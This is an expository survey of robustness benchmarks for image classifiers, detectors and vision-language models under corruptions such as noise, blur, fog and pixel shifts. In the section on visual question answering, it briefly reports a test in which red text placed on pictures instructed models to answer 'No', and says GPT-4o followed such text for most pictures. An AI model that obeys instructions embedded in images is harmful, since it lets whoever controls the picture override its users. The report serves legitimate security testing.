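A tester who doesn't know how often fog or sensor noise occurs can still apply a fixed list of simulated corruptions to every test picture and count the errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-C. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

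- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities. That makes 75 altered copies of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, or 3.75 million pictures in all.

To imitate a camera sensor in poor light, the benchmark's program adds Gaussian noise, with a larger standard deviation at each higher severity. For fog, the program first draws a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm:

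1. It puts random values at the four corners of a square.
2. It sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random amount.
3. It sets the midpoint of each side to the average of its nearest neighbours plus another random amount.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the smaller squares this creates, with smaller random amounts each time.

The program then lays this patchy pattern over the photograph. The pattern is different for every picture but does not depend on distance, so it can hide a nearby dog as thoroughly as a distant hill.

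Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen. They supply four others for tuning.

### The mean corruption error

Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the classifier's error rate for corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) the error rate of AlexNet. The corruption error is

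CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

For example, AlexNet misclassified 81.9% of the foggy pictures, averaged over the five severities, and ResNet-50 misclassified about 54.1%. ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is 54.1/81.9, or 66%. The average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), which was 76.7% for ResNet-50. The mCE measures errors relative to AlexNet's, so it is not the share of pictures misclassified. ResNet-50 misclassified about 61% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 24% of the clean ones.

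The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, so it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose. For fog it is (54.1 − 23.9)/(81.9 − 43.5), or 79%. For JPEG compression it is 132%, because ResNet-50 lost about 23 percentage points of accuracy and AlexNet lost 17. ResNet-50 still made fewer errors than AlexNet on the compressed pictures.

The table gives some of the 2019 results.

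| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE hardly changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely improved and that newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

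That conclusion depends on measuring losses in percentage points. On average, corruptions lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 points and ResNet-50's by about 37. But AlexNet started at 56.5% and kept only 37% of that accuracy, while ResNet-50 started at 76.1% and kept 51%. Robustness therefore improved when measured as the share of accuracy kept. The larger and more densely connected networks in the last three rows improved on both measures.

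### Flips between neighbouring frames

Average accuracy for each corruption and severity doesn't show which pictures a classifier gets wrong. A classifier that is right on 60% of foggy pictures might recognize 60% of the pictures under any fog pattern, or every picture under 60% of possible fog patterns. ImageNet-C has only one fog pattern per picture at each severity, so its results can't distinguish between these cases.

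Hendrycks and Dietterich's other benchmark, ImageNet-P, comes closer to asking whether a classifier treats neighbouring inputs alike. It turns each validation picture into short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which each frame differs slightly from the one before. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others it rotates, tilts, changes size or becomes brighter. The flip probability is

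FP = (neighbouring pairs with different labels) / (all neighbouring pairs)

Noise frames have no natural order, so the formula compares each one with the clean picture. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. Averaged over ten perturbations, the flip rate was 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101.

ResNet-50 changed its label between neighbouring frames about 4.8% of the time when the picture slid, 6.8% when it rotated and 11.3% when it changed size. The sliding figure is close to the 5.5% that Shifman and Weiss later measured for random one-pixel crop shifts. At 4.8% per step, a 30-pixel slide produces 1.4 label changes on average, though a few unstable pictures may account for most of them.

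The flip probability measures how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames, but not how many frames are wrong. Suppose a photograph of a bus slides through 31 frames and one classifier is wrong only in frame 16. Its label flips twice in 30 steps, so its flip probability is 6.7%. If a second classifier is wrong in every frame from 16 to 31, always with the same label, its label flips only once, and it gets a better score of 3.3% despite making 16 times as many errors.

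### Augmentation, size and data

Augmentation brought the first large improvements. On the benchmark's ResNet-50 leaderboard, a copy of which is hosted by Ecosyste.ms, combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives an mCE of 53.6%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training. Error on clean pictures stayed almost the same, at 24.2%. AugMix overlays several altered copies of a training picture. DeepAugment passes the picture through another network and distorts that network's internal features.

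Larger models trained on more pictures lowered the score further. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) tested DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million pictures, by fitting only a linear classifier to its features. The small version scored 54.3% on ImageNet-C, the base version 42.8% and the large version 31.4%. The leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* lists 28.2% for the largest version, which corresponds to misclassifying roughly 22% of the corrupted pictures.

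Size alone doesn't explain this. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a score of 61.4% for MAE, which is much larger than the small DINOv2 model but was trained only on ImageNet, although the difference in training method probably matters too. A network can also gain robustness without training on a huge collection itself. In the 2024 comparison, new networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures to imitate DINOv2 scored 50.5%, 38.6% and 29.9%, slightly better than DINOv2 versions of the same size.

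*DINOv3* (August 2025) reported that DINOv2's successor was the most robust on ImageNet-C of all the models it compared, again with a linear classifier on fixed features. Other networks adapt to the corrupted images before classifying them, and *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C* lists an mCE of 22% for one such network in 2021. That result measures something different, because the network has already processed the corruption it will face. Pretraining on web data does not guarantee robustness. The vision-language model CLIP averaged only 25.7% accuracy in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

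Noise still lowers the accuracy of strong classifiers. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models with and without Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.5% for a vision transformer that ranked 38th under noise, and from 78.4% to 30.5% for a tiny one.

### Why noise and blur do damage

Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves form the large areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form edges and fine texture. In photographs, most of the strength is in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and blur removes the same detail.

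Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that networks can rely heavily on fine detail. They trained ImageNet classifiers on images with the low spatial frequencies removed, which are the gradual changes in brightness and colour across an image. The classifiers still reached 50% accuracy, although what remained was nearly invisible to people. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the images looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy still exceeded 30%.

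They also measured sensitivity to individual frequencies by adding one wave at a time, always at the same strength, to the test pictures and recording the error rate. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. On ImageNet, some waves lowered accuracy to less than 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. Such a wave changes a typical pixel by about a tenth of the full brightness range.

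If this explanation is right, training on noisy images should teach a network to ignore fine detail, so it should do better under noise and blur but worse under fog and low contrast, which mainly change low frequencies. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark's small-image version, averaged over the severities. For the third column of results, a filter removed high frequencies from every image before it reached the network.

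| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Fast waves removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

Both methods produced the predicted trade-off. AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of transformations, mostly avoided it, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes.

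The frequency account works less well for fog. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" with the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency. When they trained a network on it, accuracy at the highest fog severity fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in photographs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also treats robustness to fog and contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise.

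A related explanation is that networks rely on texture, which consists largely of fine detail. Stylised training pictures keep the shapes of objects but take their textures from paintings, so a network can't rely on texture to identify them. Adding these pictures to the training set lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3% on Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests.

A network's design can also filter out noise. Averaging k by k pixels divides the variance of independent noise by k², so Kim and colleagues recommend larger patches for vision transformers. They support this by comparing models' accuracy rankings before and after adding noise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can rise further in the rankings than another while losing more accuracy. For one transformer, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 73.5% with 8-pixel patches and from 80.7% to 65.3% with 32-pixel patches. The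 32-pixel version still rose further in the rankings, because other models with similar clean accuracy lost even more.

Their case for average pooling is stronger. If noise with standard deviation σ is added to four neighbouring values that are all zero, the expected value of their average is still zero, but the expected value of their maximum is about σ. Replacing the first max-pooling layer of ResNet-50 with average pooling raised accuracy on noisy pictures of aircraft from 27% to 43%.

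### Training that resembles the test

A network could score well on ImageNet-C because its training included images that resemble the test corruptions. Researchers usually leave the exact corruptions out of training, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that similar-looking training images can still raise the score. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur.

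They measured resemblance with a trained network's features. For each transformation, they averaged how much it changed the features of a sample of pictures. They then used these averages to compute the distance between an augmentation and a corruption. Only the closest single example that an augmentation method produces counts. In one test, they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

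Mintun and colleagues trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the error rate and the distance from the training transformations to the corruption exceeded 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors when their training transformations were more like the corruption.

To test whether the gains carry over, they built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found both sets equally hard. The table gives average error rates, not mCE. (The ImageNet-C figures differ slightly from those above, partly because Mintun and colleagues did not save the corrupted pictures as JPEG files.)

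| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's gain shrank from almost 9 points to about 1. The best combination kept just over half of its gain, but the benefit varied widely. It lowered the error by 31 points on noise made of a single wave and by only 2 on "inverse sparkles". Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are probably not simply harder.

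Training a classifier against one corruption can also make it less robust to others. *AR2* (2025) repaired networks for individual corruptions and tested how each repair affected robustness to the other corruptions. On ImageNet-C, robustness stayed the same or improved in 138 of 210 cases and fell in the other 72.

Augmentation can still help, though a network that passes under noise won't necessarily pass under fog. *A simple way to make neural networks robust* reports that training with noise is already a strong baseline on ImageNet-C, and that adding a second network trained to produce the most harmful noise improves on it. Mintun and colleagues found that this method, called ANT, also helped with the new corruptions, lowering the error to 53.9%.

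### Corruptions that depend on distance

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or shape of the scene. For fog, they used the standard optical formula

I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β d(x))

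Here R is the clear image, A is the light from the fog itself, d is the distance in metres to the object at pixel x, and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 14% from an object 100 metres away.

To simulate motion blur, the program turns the picture into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the resulting views. Ordinary photographs have no depth measurements, so another network estimates the depth.

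Kar and colleagues set the strength of blur and other corruptions so that the corrupted pictures would be about as similar to the originals as those in ImageNet-C. Networks from the ImageNet-C leaderboard again lost much of their accuracy. They ranked in roughly the same order, but some methods had smaller advantages. ANT beat AugMix on the older corruptions but only matched it on the new ones, where adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped less.

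They found a similar gap in another task, estimating surface orientation. Training on the older corruptions lowered the error by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on the 3D versions.

The 3D corruptions are more realistic, but the evidence for this is indirect. Kar and colleagues compared their out-of-focus pictures with ones from professional effects software and found a correlation of 0.80 between the network's errors on the two sets. Both sets were simulated, so the result doesn't show that the 3D corruption matches blur from a real camera.

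### Detectors in driving scenes

A car needs an object detector, which both names each object and marks where it is. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions to three detection datasets. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places the boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, the common detector Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 on clear pictures to 12.2 on corrupted ones. It kept only a third of its score, compared with 60% on a dataset of simpler pictures.

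Adding stylised pictures to the training set raised the corrupted score on Cityscapes to 17.2 and left the clear score almost unchanged, at 36.3. The gain on real snow was much smaller, from 23.6 to 24.2 on another dataset. Later, in simulated driving scenes at severity 3, *Safety2Drive* (2025) found that snow seriously harmed a newer detector, YOLOv5, in every scenario. Detectors trained on clear days also fail in real conditions, with losses of up to 62.9% at night in tests by Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*

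The severity numbers have no physical unit, so a tester can't convert "fog, severity 3" into metres of visibility. The steps between them are also uneven. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested by Yin and colleagues correctly classified 96%, 95%, 94%, 91% and 74% of foggy pictures at severities 1 to 5, so most of the loss came in the last step. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object, in which case a wrong label is little evidence about the classifier.

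The size of the change in pixel values cannot replace a physical unit as a measure of a corruption's severity. Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector tended to do better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness alter the whole picture but preserve local structure, while impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly reduces performance.

Fog density can be given in physical units if the simulation uses distances. Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to the street scenes. The detector's score fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog's attenuation coefficient, β, rose from 0.005 to 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. These values correspond to visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres, where visibility is the distance at which 5% of an object's light still gets through. A tester can compare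 these distances with weather records, but the optical formula assumes uniform fog and leaves out water on the lens and headlight glare.

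## Tests of web-scale pretrained models under shifts and corruptions

If networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures framed like their training data, a large and varied enough training set should make them stable without special designs such as alias-free networks, because few framings would be unfamiliar. Suriya Gunasekar suggested in 2022 that, with ultra-large datasets, "accuracy/robustness might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". Alec Radford and the other developers of CLIP had argued that large-scale pretraining not tailored to one task or dataset promotes more robust systems. Models trained on more pictures generally score better on ImageNet-C, which fits this view. Shifman and Weiss, who quote both statements, tested whether large-scale training also makes models robust to one-pixel crop shifts.

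### One-pixel crop shifts

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were chosen to represent training at scale. OpenCLIP, an openly available model of the CLIP type, was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on 142 million uncaptioned ones. The comparison networks were trained only on ImageNet.

The table shows how often a shift of up to one pixel in each direction changed the predicted label or the nearest neighbour (the most similar picture of the same class). "Random" is the rate for a randomly chosen shift, and "any" is the share of pictures whose label or neighbour changed under at least one possible shift.

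| Network | Label, random | Label, any | Neighbour, random | Neighbour, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 14% | 24% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 2.1% | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 15% | 18% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 7% | 15% | 38% |

DINOv2 was trained on more than 100 times as many images as the large ConvNeXt, but it was no more stable. The two models had similar accuracy, at 84.1% and 83.5%. The small differences in their stability could be due to chance, because the test used 1,000 images.

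The two networks also differ in design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. An ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet changed its nearest neighbour for 63% of the pictures, far more than DINOv2, which is also a transformer. Large-scale training may have helped DINOv2 catch up with a good convolutional network, but its size and training method could also explain the difference.

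OpenCLIP's label results are harder to interpret. Shifman and Weiss measured its accuracy (69%) by comparing each picture with labelled examples, whereas DINOv2 had a trained linear classifier. If they also used these comparisons to count OpenCLIP's label changes, part of its instability may come from that method.

In one test, a crop window slid sideways over a photograph of a golf ball, producing 32 crops that all showed the whole ball. DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" changed drastically between crops only a few pixels apart. For a photograph of a black widow spider, the probability rose and fell in a regular pattern, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the fixed patch grid. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million pictures, but its predictions still depended on pixel position, which subsampling makes possible.

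### Labels and nearest neighbours

DINOv2's nearest neighbour changed for 38% of pictures, but its label changed for only 7%, because the nearest neighbour is decided by a much smaller margin than the label. Suppose the two pictures most similar to a golf ball photograph score 0.912 and 0.910 for similarity. If a shift lowers the first score by 0.002 and raises the second by 0.001, the nearest neighbour changes. Both neighbours are still golf balls, and the photograph may be far from the boundary with another label. With about 1,300 candidates from one class, near-ties for the most similar picture are likely to be common.

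The nearest-neighbour test is too strict for a system that only needs the label. A change of neighbour isn't an error, and it doesn't show how far the network's description of the picture moved. The test suits an image search engine, where a one-pixel shift that changes the nearest neighbour would change the first result. Shifman and Weiss defend the test on the grounds that many other programs use these descriptions and may need details that a label leaves out.

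The test is also useful for comparing networks. With the alias-free convnet, the neighbour changed for only about 10% of the pictures, so a high rate of change is not inevitable even when candidates are nearly tied.

### How far the embeddings move

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured the movement directly. They studied each picture's internal description, or embedding, scaled to be a point on a sphere of radius 1. They made several copies of each picture with different strengths of one edit, such as JPEG compression, and computed the radius r of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. If f is the model and P(x, k) is the picture x edited at strength k, then r is the smallest number for which some centre c satisfies

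‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖ ≤ r for every k

A radius of 0 means the edit has no effect on the embedding, and a radius of 1 means the embeddings are spread as widely as possible.

For JPEG compression of ImageNet pictures, the average radius was 0.038 for the large DINOv2 model and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same size. Even at a radius of 0.084, the directions of any two embeddings differ by at most about 10°. For defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger average radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP.

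The radius alone can't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that the models are generally non-robust, since it doesn't show how far apart the embeddings of different objects are. Accuracy is easier to interpret. CLIP's accuracy on unedited ImageNet pictures was 68.4%, and the nine edits they tested lowered it by 1.1 points (contrast) to 9.4 points (glass blur). The largest DINOv2 model started at 86.6% and lost 0.2 points (contrast) to 4.4 points (defocus blur). The drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the radius, so a tester could measure the radius on unlabelled pictures to predict which edits will lower accuracy most.

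In one of their checks, which used JPEG compression and a CLIP model, five equally spaced strengths gave nearly the same radius as larger samples, while random selection needed about 20 strengths. Equally spaced samples always include the weakest and strongest compression, so these two extremes probably account for most of the spread. This supports boundary tests, but the evidence comes from one edit on one model, and a small radius does not guarantee an unchanged label.

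### Questions about slightly altered pictures

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested whether small changes to a picture alter the answers of vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. After a cyclic shift of two pixels to the left, it answered "no", and the answer changed repeatedly at other small shifts. The probability of "yes" swung widely, so the two answers were not nearly tied.

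The full test used 27 altered copies of each picture:

- eight cyclic shifts, of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right
- eight changes at the border, adding or removing 4 to 16 pixels on every side
- three copies reduced to 90% of their size, two of them with a black or white border that restored the original dimensions
- two rotations, of 30° in either direction
- six copies with a short red text near the centre, such as an instruction to answer "No"

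The table gives results for NaturalBench, a set of questions about ordinary photographs. Each question comes with two photographs that require different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the photograph. "Changed" is the share of altered copies for which the model gave a different answer than it gave for the original, and "affected" is the share of photograph-question pairs whose answer changed at least once.

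| Model | Shifts: changed | Shifts: affected | All 27 copies: changed | All 27 copies: affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 14% | 93% |

The results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o come from 560 pictures. GPT-4o's 93% is misleading as a measure of visual stability, because the added texts alone changed at least one answer for 92% of the pictures. Following an instruction written across a photograph may be a serious security problem, but it has little to do with small shifts.

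The shift results are more relevant, and they show that failures are concentrated in a minority of pictures. If every answer had the same independent 8% chance of changing at each of the eight shifts, GPT-4o would have changed its answer at least once for 49% of the pictures. It did so for 19%. For those pictures, the answer changed at about two shifts in five, much the same as in the one-pixel tests of ordinary classifiers.

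Sensitivity also depended on the type of question. On another benchmark, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to 31% of counting questions but 14% of questions about the overall scene.

These shifts are cyclic, so they are less realistic than crop shifts. A few changes may also be random, since commercial services can answer identical requests differently even with random sampling turned off. Rotation can legitimately change the answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out the questions whose answers shouldn't depend on orientation. Rotation affected these less often, but it still changed a considerable number of answers.

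Stable answers were more often correct. On the original NaturalBench pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 79% of the time overall and 88% of the time when its answer stayed the same under every visual change. Accuracy on the remaining questions works out to roughly 60%. When the answer also stayed the same after the question was reworded and translated, accuracy was 91%.

A tester can use this to find doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At a setting where 92% of the selected answers were correct, their method selected 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% for a method based on Gemini's own confidence. But about one in eight of Qwen's visually stable answers was wrong, so passing all 27 tests doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

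### Mild blur and strong compression

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested many more kinds of change. They used 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven changes without a severity, such as mirroring. They tested 11 openly available models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and included nine of them in the main comparison.

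Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 47 points on MMBench but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro. MMBench is therefore the better test of how corruptions affect vision, because corrupting a picture can't lower accuracy much if the model barely uses it.

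The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two model families lost on MMBench at low, medium and high severity.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | Medium | High | InternVL3.5: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement (upsampling) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
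| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Mild glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average. Strong JPEG compression (quality 20 out of 100) lowered the scores of these two families by less than 1 point. Saxena and colleagues also report that darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, although a more detailed table gives 4.0 for the Qwen3-VL models.

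The very large losses came from the strongest settings. The largest was 34 points, for one model on pictures enlarged sixfold. The paper's summary attributes such losses partly to "mild geometric distortion", but the two families in the table lost less than 1 point under mild elastic distortion.

The effect of enlargement is puzzling, because interpolating extra pixels doesn't remove anything a person could see. Saxena and colleagues attribute the effect to interpolation artefacts. Another possible cause is that some models' software crops or resizes very large pictures before they reach the network. In that case, an engineer might fix much of the problem without retraining the model.

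Vision-language models might tolerate dark pictures better than glass blur because most of them use vision transformers, which process images in patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the detail inside a patch, while darkening preserves its layout. This explanation is plausible but untested.

Small rotations did little damage on average. A 5° rotation was not among the five most harmful mild corruptions on MMBench for any of the nine models, so it lowered each model's score by at most 2.8 points. These results don't measure the effect of the worst angle for each picture. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring them by 6.9, but some of that loss is expected, since mirroring swaps left and right and makes text hard to read.

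### Why severity is a poor guide to boundary tests

Testing only the strongest setting of each corruption can miss larger drops in accuracy at milder settings. With glass blur, the mild setting reduced MMBench accuracy more than the medium one for eight of the nine models, and the strongest setting did the least damage for both families in the table. One possible reason is that glass blur both shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result. If only the smoothing gets stronger with severity, it may gradually hide the shuffling.

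Severity labels are also unreliable for comparing corruptions. Mild glass blur can be more harmful than strong JPEG compression, so a tester who relied on the labels would overlook the blur and spend time on the compression.

Saxena and colleagues found that a stronger setting did less damage than a milder one at least once in 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect real behaviour because every model received the same corrupted pictures. But the results still depend on which questions happened to be in the sample. With 869 questions, a loss measured at low severity has a margin of error of about one point, and most losses at that severity were smaller than that. Many of the reversals may therefore be noise, particularly on MMMU-Pro, which has fewer questions and smaller effects. The reversal for glass blur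 is more convincing because it is large and recurs in almost every model.

For enlargement, elastic distortion and zoom blur, the damage grew with severity, so testing at the strongest setting reveals a weakness in the model as a whole. But a correct answer at that setting doesn't guarantee a correct answer about the same picture at milder ones. At high severity on MMBench, corruption turned 6.3% of answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. In the 1.8% of cases, a tester who checked only the corrupted picture would miss the model's failure on the clean one.

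### Larger, smaller and compressed models

In Saxena and colleagues' results for MMBench, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones of the same family, as expected if scale improves stability, but the difference was small. With each tenfold increase in parameters, the average loss fell by 0.4 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.0 for Molmo2 and 1.4 for InternVL3.5. Each trend is based on two or three models.

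Larger Qwen3-VL models did not handle strong enlargement, the worst corruption, any better. It lowered the smallest model's score by 26 points and the largest's by 29. Two versions that write out their reasoning before answering also lost about 30 points, so the extra reasoning did not compensate for the enlargement.

On MMMU-Pro, larger Qwen3-VL models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. But the image had raised accuracy by 17 points for the largest model and only 7 for the smallest, so the largest had more accuracy to lose. The bigger drops therefore need not mean that larger models have more fragile vision.

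Liu and colleagues found that the larger DINOv2 model produced more stable embeddings than the smaller one under all nine edits, but larger CLIP models generally produced less stable embeddings than smaller ones. Targeted training worked better than size alone. When they trained a CLIP model further on 20,000 ImageNet pictures to give compressed and uncompressed copies similar embeddings, the embeddings moved closer together and accuracy on unedited pictures stayed nearly the same. This training is a form of augmentation, so the improvement may not carry over to edits unlike compression.

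Newer models aren't always more stable either. LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, changed its answers least often in Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because its software shrinks pictures to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of about 1.3 pixels.

Phones and vehicles often need smaller or compressed models. Quantisation, a common compression method, stores each weight with fewer bits. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2, a model with only 500 million parameters. Each had answered 100 questions correctly on clear pictures and got three of them wrong after moderate blur. The 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97% on both clear and blurred pictures.

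The selection of questions biases this comparison, so the apparent harm from quantisation may not be real. Erol chose questions that the 4-bit model and SmolVLM2 had answered correctly, so blur could only lower their scores. The 16-bit model started with three errors, so answers that blur happened to correct could offset new errors. With 100 questions and one level of blur, the experiment can't show whether quantisation makes a model less stable, or which of the two small models handles blur better.

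### Newer commercial models

In *BRUCE*, published in August 2026, Rehman and Shafique tested more recent commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on chemistry and mathematics questions with pictures. They blurred the pictures, lowered their contrast, rotated them by 5° to 20° and cropped them.

On the easier of two chemistry sets, average accuracy under these changes fell from 85% to 80% for GPT-4.1, from 58% to 54% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 59% to 44% for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model, fell only from 87% to 84%. The averages include crops that removed as much as 80% of the picture, so they don't measure the effect of a small rotation alone.

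The scores on clean pictures also raise doubts about the test. Claude Opus 4.7 got every question wrong on the harder chemistry set. Rehman and Shafique reject an error in their software, partly because repeated runs gave the same result. But those runs used the same prompts and the same program for reading the answers, so a fault in either would have reappeared. Another model, LLaVA-NeXT, had identical accuracy with and without corruption on two of the three sets. It may have looked stable because its answers hardly depended on the picture.

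These results are therefore weak evidence about the newest models they cover. The evidence on small shifts is older. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models such as Qwen2.5-VL were tested on cyclic shifts, and OpenCLIP and DINOv2 on one-pixel crop shifts. None of these figures can replace a test of a model released in the second half of 2026.

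## Observations of real variation: video frames, bad weather and vehicles in use

Nearly all the tests described so far used pictures that a program had shifted, rotated, blurred or rendered. Researchers can look for the same failures in video without editing the images. Neighbouring frames usually show the same object from almost the same position. They differ because the camera or the object moved, the light changed, or the recording process added noise.

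### Neighbouring frames

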